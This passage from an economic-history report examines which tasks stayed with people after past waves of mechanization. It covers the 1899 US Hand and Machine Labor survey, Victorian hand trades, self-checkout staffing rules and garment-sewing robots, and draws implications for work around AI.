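# Which tasks stayed human after past mechanization waves, and what that predicts for AI

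## Machines, tasks and the work left to people

Mechanization moves a task from human hands to a machine, usually a powered one. Automation moves it to a machine that also controls its own operation, and the word covers software and artificial intelligence (AI) as well as factory equipment. Both have left work for people. Mill hands fed the spinning frames and joined broken threads, firemen stoked the boilers of steam-powered factories, and operators sat in refinery control rooms in case something went wrong. This history has practical importance again because companies now give AI systems a good deal of writing, programming and office work and ask people to check the results. The pay, demands and duration of such leftover work in the past give some indirect indication of what it may be worth now.

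### Jobs and tasks

A task is one distinct step of production, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Machines rarely take over a whole bundle at once, so researchers who study automation count tasks. For example, O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, lists 28 tasks for a supermarket cashier, including answering the phone and mopping the floor. Six of them cover most of what a shopper sees: answering questions, scanning goods, taking payment, bagging, handling returns and checking the age of anyone buying alcohol.

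When the store installs self-checkout, the cashier no longer scans, takes payment or bags. The machine does only part of that work, and the customer does the rest for free. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024), in *Pseudo-Automation*, therefore treat self-checkout more as a way of shifting labor onto customers than as real automation. They interviewed 22 current and former cashiers about the work that remained. Staff still checked ages and removed items that customers had scanned but no longer wanted. These are residual tasks, which people still do after machines have taken over the work around them. The cashiers also had new tasks, meaning tasks that did not exist before the machine, such as watching several customers at once and clearing the alarm when someone shifted a bag on the weight sensor.

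A task left to people can also change while keeping its name, and a count of the workers doing it would not show the change. When shoppers with a few items went to self-checkout machines, the cashiers who stayed at the ordinary lanes got the overloaded carts, and some found the work more tiring than before.

An oversight role is a job that consists mostly of tending, monitoring, inspecting or approving what machines do. A self-checkout attendant nearly fits this definition, but watches the customers at least as much as the machines. Many oversight roles include checking, which means judging whether an output is correct and fit for use. Of the tasks in these roles, checking matters most in work with AI.

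Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that a list of tasks captures what someone can itemize but misses tacit knowledge, relationships and the way one step leads into another. They review a widely used set of 2023 estimates of how many tasks in each occupation a language model could help with, and cite a 2026 test in which three newer AI models reapplied the 2023 scoring rules. Their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental with physical work, so oversight is among the kinds of work that this method measures worst.

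The boundaries between jobs can also move. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a November 2026 study, draws on recent theory in which AI splits and regroups jobs, even when no task is fully automated, by changing the cost of doing a task or handing it to someone else. AI can separate a task from a job whose tasks are loosely connected, leaving a narrower job, but a job whose tasks depend on each other may stay whole.

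### Three effects of automation

The task model is the framework economists use most often to work out how automation affects demand for labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used it in *Automation and New Tasks* to interpret recent changes in US employment. In the model, a firm needs many tasks done to make its product and gives each one to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Automation then affects workers in three ways.

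The displacement effect occurs when a machine takes over a task, which reduces demand for the work of the people who did it. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Because the task now costs less, the firm can lower its prices and sell more, so it needs more of the tasks that people still do. Customers also have money left over to spend elsewhere. The third effect is the creation of new tasks, which brings labor back into production.

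The net effect depends on the machine. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, explains that savings are large when the machine is very productive and the skill it replaces is scarce. A machine that costs only slightly less than the worker still displaces workers, but it saves too little to create much new demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies, and Moradi and colleagues include self-checkout among them.

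*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) estimates how displacement and new tasks affected wages and hours in the United States between 1980 and 2016. It divides workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, race and whether they were born in the country. A group that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation saw its wages fall 12 percent relative to other groups and its hours per person fall 8.2 percent. A group that gained 10 percent in new tasks saw relative wages rise 8.5 percent and hours rise 26 percent. Taken at face value, a group with both changes would have ended up slightly behind other groups in pay and well ahead in hours. These comparisons between groups leave out the productivity effect, which can raise everyone's wages, so a 12 percent relative loss doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's pay fell by 12 percent.

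In the model, new tasks also have different effects from tools that speed up old ones. New tasks for people raise wages, but faster tools may not. If builders want only a limited number of holes, for example, a better drill means less work for drillers. Talk of technology "augmenting" workers tends to blur this distinction.

### Four reasons a task stays human

Some tasks stay with people only until someone builds a machine that can do them. A self-checkout's weight sensor can detect that something in the bagging area has moved, but it cannot distinguish theft from a customer rearranging groceries, so a person has to go and look.

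In other cases a machine could do the task but would cost more than the worker. Low wages alone can keep people doing such work for a long time, but employers may mechanize it once wages rise or equipment prices fall, even without a new invention.

A machine may itself create tasks for people. Someone has to fire the boiler, tend the loom or clear errors at the self-checkout station. This work often grows as the machine spreads, but improvements to the machine can reduce it. For example, a more accurate sensor produces fewer false alarms to clear.

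Finally, a law, a contract or a customer may require a person. Restrepo notes that some customers might prefer to deal with humans. Recent self-checkout rules show how laws can require them. Rosenquist and Stilley (2026) report in *From Long Beach to Providence* that a rule requiring one employee for every three self-checkout stations took effect in Long Beach, California, in September 2025. Rhode Island's law, the first by a state, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and will require grocery stores to run one staffed lane for every three self-service stations, except at night and in emergencies. The City of Costa Mesa, also in California, bars alcohol and tobacco from self-checkout in its *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026), which leaves age checks to employees even if a camera could do them.

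Governments can adopt such rules without proof that the machines perform poorly. Supporters of the Long Beach rule said that it would reduce theft, but the city manager, Modica (2025), told the council in *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* that the city had no local data showing a rise in theft at self-checkout. The news site LAist reported in October 2025 that the grocery workers' union sponsored the measure and complained that one employee sometimes oversaw five or six machines. At least four stores responded to the rule by closing their self-checkout lanes. A legal requirement lasts only while it has political support, and an employer who doesn't want to pay for a human attendant can stop using the machine.

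### Pay, skill, bargaining power and duration

We can judge whether the work left to people was worth having by four outcomes. The simplest is pay, which is most informative when compared with what other workers earned at the time.

Skill here means expertise, the ability to do a task that most workers cannot do without training. Deskilling is a change that lets less skilled workers do what skilled workers did before. Restrepo cites the early textile industry, where women and children tended the spinning and weaving machines that replaced skilled artisans. Work can get harder without requiring more skill in this sense. One dollar-store cashier told Moradi and colleagues that ordinary checkout was easy and that self-checkout errors were sometimes really difficult to fix. But plenty of people can learn to fix them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers* page lists no educational requirement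 and at most a few weeks of training, and it puts median pay at $15.81 an hour in May 2025, against $24.51 for all occupations.

Bargaining power is workers' ability to win better pay or terms because the employer would lose by doing without them. It depends on how much damage a stoppage would do and how quickly the employer could find replacements. An attendant who walks away from six self-checkout stations can hold up six lines of shoppers, but has little bargaining power if a manager can step in. Workers with bargaining power can earn a rent, the part of a wage above what they could get elsewhere. Restrepo's version of the task model excludes rents by assuming that all firms pay the same wage to workers of a given kind. This makes the model easier to solve, but leaves it unable to explain why two groups with similar skills ended up with very different pay after the same wave of mechanization.

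The last outcome is duration, or how long the task stayed with people and how many of them it employed during that time. Pay and headcount can move in opposite directions, so average pay alone can make job losses look like a gain for workers. Suppose a store employs eight cashiers at $15 an hour and two supervisors at $25, for an average of $17 and an hourly wage bill of $170. Self-checkout replaces six of the cashiers. The four people left earn $20 on average, 18 percent more than before, although nobody got a raise, and the hourly wage bill drops to $80. Even if the store raises all four wages by a tenth, the bill is only $88.

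Real figures for US cashiers show the same pattern. O*NET OnLine lists 3,157,200 cashiers in 2024 with median pay of $14.99 an hour, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 3,106,300 in 2025 with median pay of $15.81. Median pay rose 5.5 percent before inflation while about 51,000 jobs disappeared. Machines may have had little to do with a single year's change, but the rise in pay doesn't show how the people who left fared.

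### Two traps in the record

Trades that survived are better recorded than trades that vanished. When Congress ordered the survey of hand and machine production in 1894, it already recognized that the men who knew the old methods were dying out. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, report that in 13 cases the agents for the survey, which appeared in 1899, had to go abroad to find a hand workshop to compare with an American factory. Generalizing from the surviving trades will therefore overstate how well human work withstands mechanization. Recent research has the same problem. The cashiers in the self-checkout interviews had all kept their jobs after the machines were introduced, so their relative calm about job loss is weak evidence of how many jobs were lost.

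A task can also survive mechanization for decades and then decline. Kroger supermarkets in Atlanta introduced the first self-checkout machines in 1986, according to the Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*. Almost forty years later, the United States still had more than three million cashiers, and for much of that time an observer could reasonably have concluded that machines had failed to replace them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* now ranks cashiers first, projecting a loss of 200,600 jobs between 2025 and 2035. That is about 6 percent in a decade, and even as the occupation shrinks, the bureau expects about 521,300 openings a year as employers replace people who leave.

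### Five waves of machines

The evidence comes from five waves that overlapped substantially. Their dates are rough because each technology took decades to spread. The least familiar wave is continuous-process plant, in which material flows through the equipment without stopping, as oil does in a refinery.

| Wave | Rough period | What machines took over | Typical work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
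| Textile mills | From the 1770s, first in Britain | Spinning, then weaving | Feeding machines, joining broken threads |
| Steam-powered factories | Mostly the 19th century | Cutting, stitching, polishing and other steps of hand trades | Tending machines, firing boilers, inspecting goods |
| Continuous-process plant | Mostly the 20th century | Moving, heating and mixing materials | Watching instruments, stepping in after a fault |
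| Computers | From the 1950s | Calculation, record-keeping, control of machine tools | Solving unfamiliar problems, dealing with people, irregular manual work |
| AI | Language models in wide use since late 2022 | Drafting text, writing code, answering questions | Checking and approving output, labeling data |

Restrepo writes that spinning and weaving machines took tasks from skilled artisans, while robots and software in recent decades took them mainly from workers in the middle of the pay scale. Acemoglu and colleagues trace the standard explanation for the computer wave to a 2003 paper by David Autor and coauthors, which argued that computers replaced people in routine tasks, the kind a programmer can write out as step-by-step instructions. Language models learn from examples and now do many tasks that nobody managed to write out that way. Whether a task is routine separated human work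 from computer work for half a century, but it is a poor guide to what AI will leave to people.

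## What an 1899 survey counted in American factories

The most detailed record of what machines did to individual tasks comes from the steam-powered factories of the nineteenth-century United States. In a first report to Congress in 1886, Carroll D. Wright, the federal Commissioner of Labor, noted that one worker with ordinary hand tools turned and fitted a single musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three workers with specialized machines finished between 125 and 150. Congress later ordered a fuller survey, which took five years and filled almost 1,600 pages. The Department of Labor published it as *Hand and Machine Labor*.

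### How the survey worked

Wright's agents chose narrowly defined products, such as triangular saw files four inches long, and documented how a hand workshop and a modern factory each made them. Of the 672 pairs of hand and factory methods, 626 were for manufactured goods. For every task, the agents recorded the tools, the source of power, the workers' occupations, the time taken and the labor cost. They then matched each hand task to the factory task or tasks that did the same work, and scaled the times to a standard quantity because factories nearly always produced more.

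The results were too complicated for the statisticians of the day. Wright wrote in 1900 that nobody could add up the figures, although a summary would be "of the greatest possible value". For the next century, researchers took little more than anecdotes from the tables. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) describe how they turned the volumes into data a computer can analyze in *Digitizing Carroll D. Wright's "Hand and Machine Labor" Study*.

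Wright wanted a stark contrast between hand and machine production. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode quote instructions that sent the agents to factories with the most highly developed machinery and to workshops using "the most old-fashioned and primitive of hand methods". Only about a quarter of the hand records describe workshops of the 1890s. For the rest, the agents used old records or looked for people who had once made the article by hand, and one record goes back to 1813. On average the hand data are 27 years older than the factory data, so some of the difference between them reflects other changes over that time. The products are also not a random sample, because Wright left out goods such as bicycles, which nobody had ever made by hand.

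These choices exaggerate the change, though probably not wildly. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, calculate that the time savings in the survey imply that manufacturing productivity grew 1.8 percent a year throughout the nineteenth century. They roughly estimate that it actually grew 1.5 percent a year. Over a hundred years, the higher rate produces a sixfold gain and the lower rate a gain of about 4.4-fold.

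### One hundred pairs of shoes

Unit 71 of the survey compares hand and machine production of 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes. The hand producer was a shoemaker making a single pair for a customer, and the machine producer was a factory making a run of 1,500 pairs. The shoemaker performed 72 tasks, while the factory performed 173, 80 of them with steam power.

The factory did not do all of the shoemaker's work. A shoemaker traced each customer's foot and carved a last, the wooden form a shoe is shaped around. This took 54 minutes a pair, or about 90 hours for 100 different pairs. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes from a supplier with a lathe and used them for thousands of pairs. This was possible only because its customers accepted standard sizes.

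Choosing the leather, by contrast, became more work. A shoemaker did it in one step, but the factory cut the parts of a shoe from different hides, so its workers sorted and matched leather in eight operations to make the finished pair look as if it came from one hide. This required a good eye but no machinery. Other workers still cut out parts with scissors and knives.

Even the steam-powered tasks needed someone at the machine. In a 1912 description, the trimmer holds a half-made shoe upside down against a fast revolving edge and turns the shoe so that the blade removes the surplus leather without cutting the upper. The worker had to be quick and accurate because the machine left little chance to correct a mistake. Tending this machine involved much more than switching it on. Other workers in the factory repaired the shoemaking machines and fired the steam engine.

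### Where the factory's tasks came from

The shoe factory was typical in some respects. Atack and colleagues found that, across 610 products, 67 percent of hand tasks carried over one for one, meaning that the agents could match each to a single factory task with the same content. Another 28 percent survived but were split up or merged with other tasks, and only 4 percent vanished.

| Origin of the factory task | Share of factory tasks | Share of working time | Share of tasks using steam or water power |
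|---|---|---|---|
| One hand task, carried over | 46% | 56% | 47% |
| One hand task, split into several | 15% | 17% | 62% |
| Several hand tasks, merged into one | 4% | 7% | 81% |
| Several hand tasks, regrouped into several | 2% | 4% | 66% |
| New in the factory | 33% | 16% | 37% |
| All factory tasks | 100% | 100% | 48% |

Roughly half of all factory tasks used no steam or water power. Multiplying the shares in the table shows that about a quarter of factory tasks were old hand tasks still done without power, and another fifth were new tasks done without power. Unpowered tasks took up 48 percent of working time, even though the agents had picked factories for their advanced machinery. Wright, however, believed that these tasks were mostly simple and unimportant.

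The survey's wording gives a rough indication of whether this work stayed unpowered because no machine could do it. Each task description begins with a verb such as "cutting" or "sewing". Without looking at the survey, a member of the research team who knew the history of technology marked the verbs for which some machine existed anywhere in the world by the end of the century. The most common marked verbs were cutting, sewing, smoothing, stitching and conveying. The most common unmarked verbs were making, overseeing, putting, finishing and marking, which were left out because they depended on human judgment and varied from case to case.

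Atack and colleagues' figures for this sorting imply that about seven in ten of the unpowered tasks with a hand counterpart had a verb classed as feasible to mechanize. The verb is a crude guide, since a machine that cuts sheet iron is no help in cutting soft leather around a flaw. Still, the result suggests that machines could have done much of the hand work in these factories, and that cost or convenience, not just a lack of suitable machinery, kept it with people.

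### Firemen, foremen and inspectors

The new tasks are the closest historical counterpart to the work that AI might create. The engineers and firemen who ran the steam engines did about 15 percent of them. Roughly another 20 percent were supervision and inspection, a group in which Atack and colleagues include packers and finishers as well as foremen, inspectors and examiners. That group therefore made up about 7 percent of all factory tasks, but probably a smaller share of working time, because many new tasks were brief.

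Atack and colleagues attribute this work to the division of labor. A shoemaker followed a shoe from the hide to the customer and answered for the result. In a factory that divided the work into 173 tasks, no one had that role, so the owner had to pay someone to inspect the finished goods and keep the line moving. Inspection in these factories therefore grew largely out of handoffs between people. An AI system that carries out a long series of steps by itself has fewer handoffs. If it still creates a lot of checking, the reason will have to be something else, such as its errors or the harm done when an error gets through.

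New tasks also provided less work than their number suggests. On average, factory production took about a seventh of the time that hand production did, so a batch of goods that took 100 hours by hand would take about 14 in a factory. The abandoned tasks had taken 3 percent of hand time, or three hours, and the new tasks took 16 percent of factory time, or a little over two hours. Atack and colleagues conclude from these percentages that new tasks raised the demand for labor, but the percentages are shares of different totals.

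For each batch, the new tasks did not make up even for the small amount of work that vanished outright, let alone for the time saved on everything else. Manufacturing employment grew because factories sold far more goods. Manufacturing's share of the US labor force rose from about 5 percent in 1800 to at least 15 percent by 1900. This was a very large productivity effect, and a technology that saves as much labor would not repeat it without a similar increase in sales.

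Some of the new work was also short-lived. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2025), in *Wage Inequality in American Manufacturing, 1820–1940*, traced the switch from steam to electricity in Massachusetts. Electric motors supplied 1.5 percent of the horsepower in the state's factories in 1895, a third in 1920 and over 60 percent in 1938. Factories that ran on electric motors needed far fewer people to haul coal and feed it to a boiler, so many of these jobs, which the steam engine had created, disappeared.

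### Power and the division of labor

It would be natural to credit the sevenfold saving in time to steam. To test this, Atack and colleagues took 4,405 operations that the agents had matched between hand and factory production. In the factory, these took 17 percent of the original time on average. The researchers then compared powered and unpowered operations within the same product, using an equation that can be written as:

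change in log time = product effect + type-of-match effect + λ × powered

Here "powered" equals 1 if the factory used steam or water anywhere in the operation and 0 otherwise. The estimate of λ is −1.037, so power cut the time by an extra 65 percent. Since 55 percent of the operations used power, its average contribution was 0.55 × 1.037, or 0.57, about a third of the total log reduction of 1.76. In hours, power alone would have cut a 100-hour job to about 56, and everything else about the factory would have cut it further to 17.

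A third may still be too high, because factory owners presumably bought machines first for the tasks where they expected to save the most time. That would make power look more effective than it was in general. Atack and colleagues used the sorted verbs to correct for this. Whether a stitching machine existed anywhere did not depend on any one owner's plans, so they could use this information to isolate the part of mechanization that owners did not choose. The correction lowers the share due to power to about 24 percent.

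The division of labor accounts for another 16 percent of the gain. Atack and colleagues measured it by the number of operations and the fraction of them that the average worker performed. High-volume production and shorter working days each account for 2 or 3 percent, and the greater age of the hand records accounts for almost 10 percent. About a third remains unexplained. The estimates for everything except power are weaker, because the researchers had no equivalent of the verb test for them and could report only correlations.

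### Why skilled workers lost ground

The division of labor looks even more important in explaining who did the work. For the deskilling study, Atack and colleagues collected 1,703 occupational titles from the survey and used a later census classification to sort them into four groups: white-collar workers, skilled blue-collar workers, semi-skilled operatives and common laborers. Two researchers coded the titles separately and agreed on 94 percent of them. They counted an operation as deskilled if operatives and laborers did a larger share of the work in the factory than in the hand shop.

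By that definition, deskilling occurred in 36 percent of 4,398 matched operations. On an average operation, skilled blue-collar workers' share of the work fell from 43 percent to 12 percent. The change was usually complete. In 30 percent of the operations, skilled workers had done the whole task by hand and less skilled workers did all of it in the factory.

Powered machinery explains only a small part of this. Using the verbs again, Atack and colleagues estimate that power raised the chance of deskilling by 10 percentage points. Just over half of the operations used power, so it accounts for 5.6 of the 36 points, or about 16 percent. Skilled workers' share also fell in operations that used no powered machinery, from 42 percent to about 18 percent.

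The average worker in the hand shops performed about half of the operations needed to make the product, compared with 9 percent in the factories. In a further analysis that also allows for the scale of production, this narrowing of jobs explains about 46 percent of the deskilling, and power explains 8 percent.

Part of the result comes from using job titles to measure skill. The time a shoemaker spends sorting leather counts as skilled work, while a factory hand who sorts leather all day counts as an operative, even if both judge leather equally well. Splitting up a craft therefore registers as deskilling even where the individual steps are as hard as before. The figures do show that far fewer people needed an artisan's long training. That made factory workers easier to replace, however good they became at their one task.

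Census records support the same conclusion. In *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, Katz and Margo (2014) studied several thousand manufacturing establishments from 1880 and estimated that the share of unskilled workers was 13 percentage points higher in those with steam power than in those without any power. When they compared establishments with similar numbers of workers, the difference almost disappeared. Steam factories used more unskilled labor mainly because they were bigger, and bigger factories divided the work more finely.

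### The shrinking middle

White-collar work grew in manufacturing while production work was being deskilled. Katz and Margo found that between 1850 and 1910, skilled blue-collar workers fell from 39 percent of the manufacturing workforce to 23 percent, while operatives and unskilled workers rose from 58 percent to 65 percent. White-collar workers grew fastest, from 3 percent to 12 percent, as larger factories needed managers, clerks and salespeople. Their work barely appears in the 1899 survey because the agents recorded production tasks.

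In the economy as a whole, by contrast, skilled blue-collar workers made up about 12 percent of all workers in both 1850 and 1910, partly because construction employed more of them as cities grew. Low-skilled jobs fell from 58 percent of the total to 52 percent as people left farm labor. Atack and colleagues report that artisans' pay stayed roughly stable relative to unskilled pay over the century. These are averages for broad groups, so we can't tell from them whether a shoemaker who lost his customers to a factory found work as good.

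In 1850, blacksmiths made pots, plows and other metal goods in towns all over the country. As specialized factories undercut them, some shops survived by switching to repair and others closed. Repair was a residual task that could not support the whole trade. By the end of the century, the manufacturing census had stopped counting blacksmithing as an industry.

### What different tasks paid

The survey gives the labor cost of each operation, which Atack and colleagues used to measure how pay varied within hand shops and factories for 496 products. A worker one standard deviation above the average earned about 15 percent more than the average in a hand shop and about 33 percent more in a factory. In more than a quarter of the hand shops, only one person worked on the product, so there was no inequality to measure. The finer division of labor accounts for roughly 70 percent of the increase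 in pay inequality from hand shops to factories, and powered machinery accounts for the rest.

Work around the machines appeared at both ends of this wider scale. Steam engines needed skilled people to install and maintain them and unskilled people to move coal. In a sewing machine factory with 57 workers, three machinists earned $2.50 a day making dies and keeping the machinery in order, which put them among the better-paid workers there, according to Katz and Margo. The engineer earned $3.00 and the foreman who oversaw the factory earned $3.50. The factory had only a few of these well-paid jobs.

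Inspection did not always pay more than other work. In a factory that made steel garden rakes, six men carried out 16 operations. The last, "inspecting rakes and overseeing the establishment", took 24 minutes for every dozen rakes and went to a 40-year-old man on $3.00 a day. The first, cutting the iron with water-powered shears, took less than two and a half minutes and also went to a 40-year-old man on $3.00 a day, quite possibly the same one. In a small factory, an experienced worker could do the checking along with other tasks, with no separate wage for it.

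Factory machine work could also pay well, as later figures for shoemaking show. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1914) reported that men's average full-time weekly earnings in 1913 ranged from $14.46 for assemblers to $27.60 for Goodyear welters, who ran the machines that sewed on the strip of leather joining the upper to the sole. Women's ranged from $8.56 for those who smoothed finished shoes by hand to $13.45 for vampers, who stitched the front parts of the uppers. The highest average for women was below the lowest for men, so pay cannot have depended only on how hard each task was.

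Bargaining power may explain some of these differences, but the 1899 survey lacks the data to test this. It has no information on unions, strikes, or what a stoppage at one machine would have cost the owner. It also leaves out prices and revenues, so it doesn't show how much a factory could have afforded to pay. The agents' original forms had spaces for workers' names and factory addresses. Historians might have used these to match the wages to records of labor disputes, but the department withheld them to protect the firms, and Congress later ordered the forms destroyed.

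## Hand work that survived because machines failed or cost more

Machines could already do much of the unpowered work in the 1899 survey. But an employer still has to decide whether a machine costs less than the workers it would replace. That comparison helps explain why hand work lasts and why it often pays so badly.

### The cost threshold

Mechanizing a task saves money when:

machine cost per unit < hourly wage ÷ units a worker makes per hour

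The machine's cost per piece includes its purchase price, spread over everything it will make, plus power, repairs, spoiled material and the wages of anyone who tends it. Suppose a worker earns $12 an hour and finishes six pieces in that time, so each piece costs $2.00. If a machine can make a piece for $1.80, the owner has a reason to buy it. If the worker's pay drops to $10.50, hand work costs only $1.75 a piece and that reason disappears. The worker keeps the task but earns an eighth less. If a better machine then lowers the cost to $1.50, the wage has to fall to $9.00 for hand work to match it.

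The same calculation applies to a machine that works badly. If it ruins one piece in ten, or needs someone beside it to straighten the material, each good piece costs more. There is therefore often no clear distinction between a machine that failed and one that cost too much.

Allen (2016) uses this reasoning in *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions* to explain why inventors in eighteenth-century Britain built the first successful spinning machines. Around 1600, women's wages in England were about 30 percent of men's. The wool trade then grew until it needed 62 percent of the country's women as spinners, and by 1770 women's wages had reached 75 percent of men's. Allen calculates that early spinning machines would have returned only a few percent a year at seventeenth-century wages, but 20 to 35 percent at eighteenth-century wages.

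French manufacturers had access to the same technology. In 1771 an English manufacturer working for the French government had a spinning jenny brought over from Lancashire. The jenny was a small machine that spun several threads at once, and the French state subsidized its use. But French spinners' wages were low relative to the price of equipment. In 1790 France had about 900 jennies, less than 5 percent of the number in England.

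### Hand trades in Victorian Britain

In many British trades, too, labor was cheap enough to slow the adoption of machines. The socialist historian Raphael Samuel collected examples in his 1977 essay "Workshop of the World". He argued that by the later nineteenth century steam and machinery had reached most parts of the British economy but dominated very few. The Lancashire cotton industry, the usual example of the industrial revolution in popular accounts, was an exception.

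A London Review of Books review of Samuel's essays describes many of his cases. In some trades, the material was too irregular for machines. A leatherworker told a royal commission in 1892 that machinery would never get into the trade "until you can grow all the animals of one size" with the same blemishes. In other trades, the machine did only part of the job. An 1824 machine was meant to make complete pins, but forty years later people often still put the heads on by hand. Quality also mattered. As late as 1914, railwaymen trusted rivets put in by hand more than rivets put in by machine.

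Paint manufacturers in Newcastle employed women to carry pots of lead weighing 30 to 50 pounds up 15-foot ladders. Hoists were already available, but the manufacturers were unenthusiastic about them because hoists needed maintenance and ladders did not. Employers made different choices where labor was scarcer, as in the United States, where "navvy" came to mean a steam-powered digger patented there in 1841. In Britain the word still meant a laborer with a shovel, and these laborers did much of the heavy work on large construction projects into the 1890s.

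Sometimes workers preferred the hand method. *The lost worlds of Raphael Samuel*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, describes potters who refused to mechanize their wheels and employed women to turn them by jumping on one foot for hours. The potters' craft survived partly because these women did exhausting work for little money.

Mechanizing some steps of production also created more hand work in the others, through the productivity effect. Sawmills turned out only crude products, but they made wood cheaper, so cabinetmakers and other woodworkers could sell former luxuries to working-class customers. By the 1870s some commentators were worrying about miners who owned pianos. In coal mining, steam-powered pumps and ventilation made it possible to dig more and deeper pits, where men cut the coal with picks.

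That extra demand did not reliably raise pay. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reproduces figures for men who cut coal in Northumberland. They earned 2.75 shillings a shift in 1800–1802 and 2.70 in 1822, while consumer prices rose by about a tenth. Their pay had risen to 3.37 shillings by 1835. The industry had grown rapidly, but so had the number of people willing to work in it.

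Mining and quarrying still took skill. In a separate 1977 study, excerpted on The Victorian Web, Samuel wrote that the work combined a laborer's strength with an artisan's precision and left everything to the worker's judgment. New equipment could make the work more dangerous. Explosives killed more miners and quarrymen, and lung disease rose sharply because of the dust from steam-powered drills.

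Samuel tended to collect examples rather than count them, and a common complaint about this kind of history is that examples, however many, don't show how typical they were. A more basic objection is that "survived" implies hand trades stood still while industry changed around them. *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990) argues mainly against economic historians who divided Britain into a small modern sector and a large stagnant one, but its evidence is relevant here too. It shows that metalworkers in Birmingham and Sheffield developed new hand tools and alloys, and that workshops divided jobs into quick, repetitive steps that teenage girls performed under close supervision. Cotton manufacturers ran steam-powered spinning mills and employed hand-loom weavers at the same time, partly to spread their risks.

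These trades reduced the labor cost per unit of hand work by raising output per worker, while others did so by cutting wages. Hand work can therefore last without making anyone poorer, if the hand method keeps improving. Samuel would probably have accepted much of this, since he described small-scale enterprise as the soil in which industrial growth was rooted. The objection weakens the view that surviving hand work was a leftover more than it weakens his evidence that there was a great deal of it.

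### Sewing clothes

Garment sewing is one of the largest remaining hand trades, with tens of millions of workers worldwide. Sewing machines have made the stitches since the nineteenth century, but a person still picks up the cut pieces, smooths them, lines up the edges and guides them under the needle.

Cloth is difficult for a robot to handle because it has no fixed shape. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes how a robot separating two layers of slippery fabric distorts them if it uses too much force and fails to grip them if it uses too little. Knits are harder because they stretch. The American company SoftWear Automation planned a robotic T-shirt factory, but its chief executive told The Business of Fashion that the company had run into trouble with knitted fabrics, and described the T-shirt as a simple garment made of a complex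 material.

Garment-making machines have recently improved substantially. In the United States, a project with the clothing company HanesBrands set out to automate six steps of T-shirt making, and the ARM Institute's *Automated T Shirt Assembly System* page lists it as completed in 2025. In October 2026 the Chinese company Aitu launched a sewing robot called Aini. According to company figures reported in *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人* (易, 2026), an article for the business site Huxiu, a shirt line that uses seven of these robots with automatic cutting and delivery equipment now needs 12 workers, down from 40, and makes up to 1,000 plain shirts in a 20-hour day.

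So far the robots mostly do the easier tasks. The fashion company Peacebird bought eight and uses them for cuffs, collars and the button bands on shirt fronts. *时装厂来了机器人裁缝* (叶, 2026) explains that the factory sorts its operations into three classes of difficulty and that these tasks are in the easiest, which covers over 70 percent of the work in making clothes. Putting in a zipper is in the hardest class. Aitu says its robots pick up ordinary fabrics 93 to 99 percent of the time, but they still handle mesh and three-dimensional seams poorly.

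Small error rates add up when a garment has many parts. Xinhua reported a 97 percent success rate for separating pieces of a single type of fabric. If a shirt required 20 such separations and errors were independent, about 54 percent of shirts would have no separation errors. A worker would have to correct the rest, unless the robot could detect the error and try again.

Aitu's prices make it possible to estimate the threshold. Each robot costs 308,000 yuan, about five years' pay for a migrant worker in Chinese manufacturing, so a worker costs around 61,600 yuan a year, or roughly $9,000. *巧手机器人齐上阵 智能缝制提质增效* (朱, 贺 and 许, 2026) reports that a robot works at only 50 to 70 percent of a person's speed but can replace two or three workers by running around the clock. If it replaces two and a half workers, it saves 154,000 yuan a year and pays for itself in two years, which matches the company's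 own estimate for areas with average labor costs.

The same robot running for a single shift at 60 percent of human speed would save about 37,000 yuan a year and take more than eight years to pay off, not counting electricity and repairs. PYMNTS's *Robots Crack the Factories Automation Couldn’t Touch* reports that automated garment plants are viable only with steady, high-volume orders, so basics and repeat orders are automated first. A factory that makes small batches of changing styles has more reason to keep its sewing workers.

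Low wages also lengthen the time a robot takes to pay for itself. In a country where sewing workers earned a quarter as much, even a robot running day and night would need eight years. For decades clothing companies have responded to rising wages by moving production to cheaper countries, so the work stayed human but went to different people. Aitu's chief executive told 叶 that garment production is still leaving China for Southeast Asia. Yet the company already exports its robots to Vietnam, Thailand and Uzbekistan.

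This arrangement may end because too few people are willing to sew at the wage that keeps hand sewing cheaper than a machine. Chinese clothing factories report 20 to 30 percent fewer workers than they need. Rural migrants have long filled these jobs, but their average age reached 43.3 in 2025, and the share of them in their twenties fell from 21.1 percent to 15.8 percent in five years. The larger clothing firms had a profit margin of only about 4 percent in 2025, so they have little room to raise pay to attract younger workers.

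This will take years. Aitu expects its factory to be able to produce 10,000 robots a year once it adds a second line in 2027. If each robot replaced two or three people, a year's output would do the work of 20,000 to 30,000 people, a tiny fraction of the world's garment workers. Aitu's parent company has warned investors that robots contribute very little to its revenue and that large-scale adoption is uncertain. Aitu's chief executive expects machines to handle the great majority of garment production steps in about ten years.

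### Picking soft fruit

Picking soft fruit requires both searching and delicate handling. Strawberries on the same plant ripen at different times and hang among leaves, so a picker has to find the ripe ones, pick them without bruising them, and leave the rest for another pass a few days later. A wheat harvester can cut everything at once because the whole field ripens together and grain doesn't bruise.

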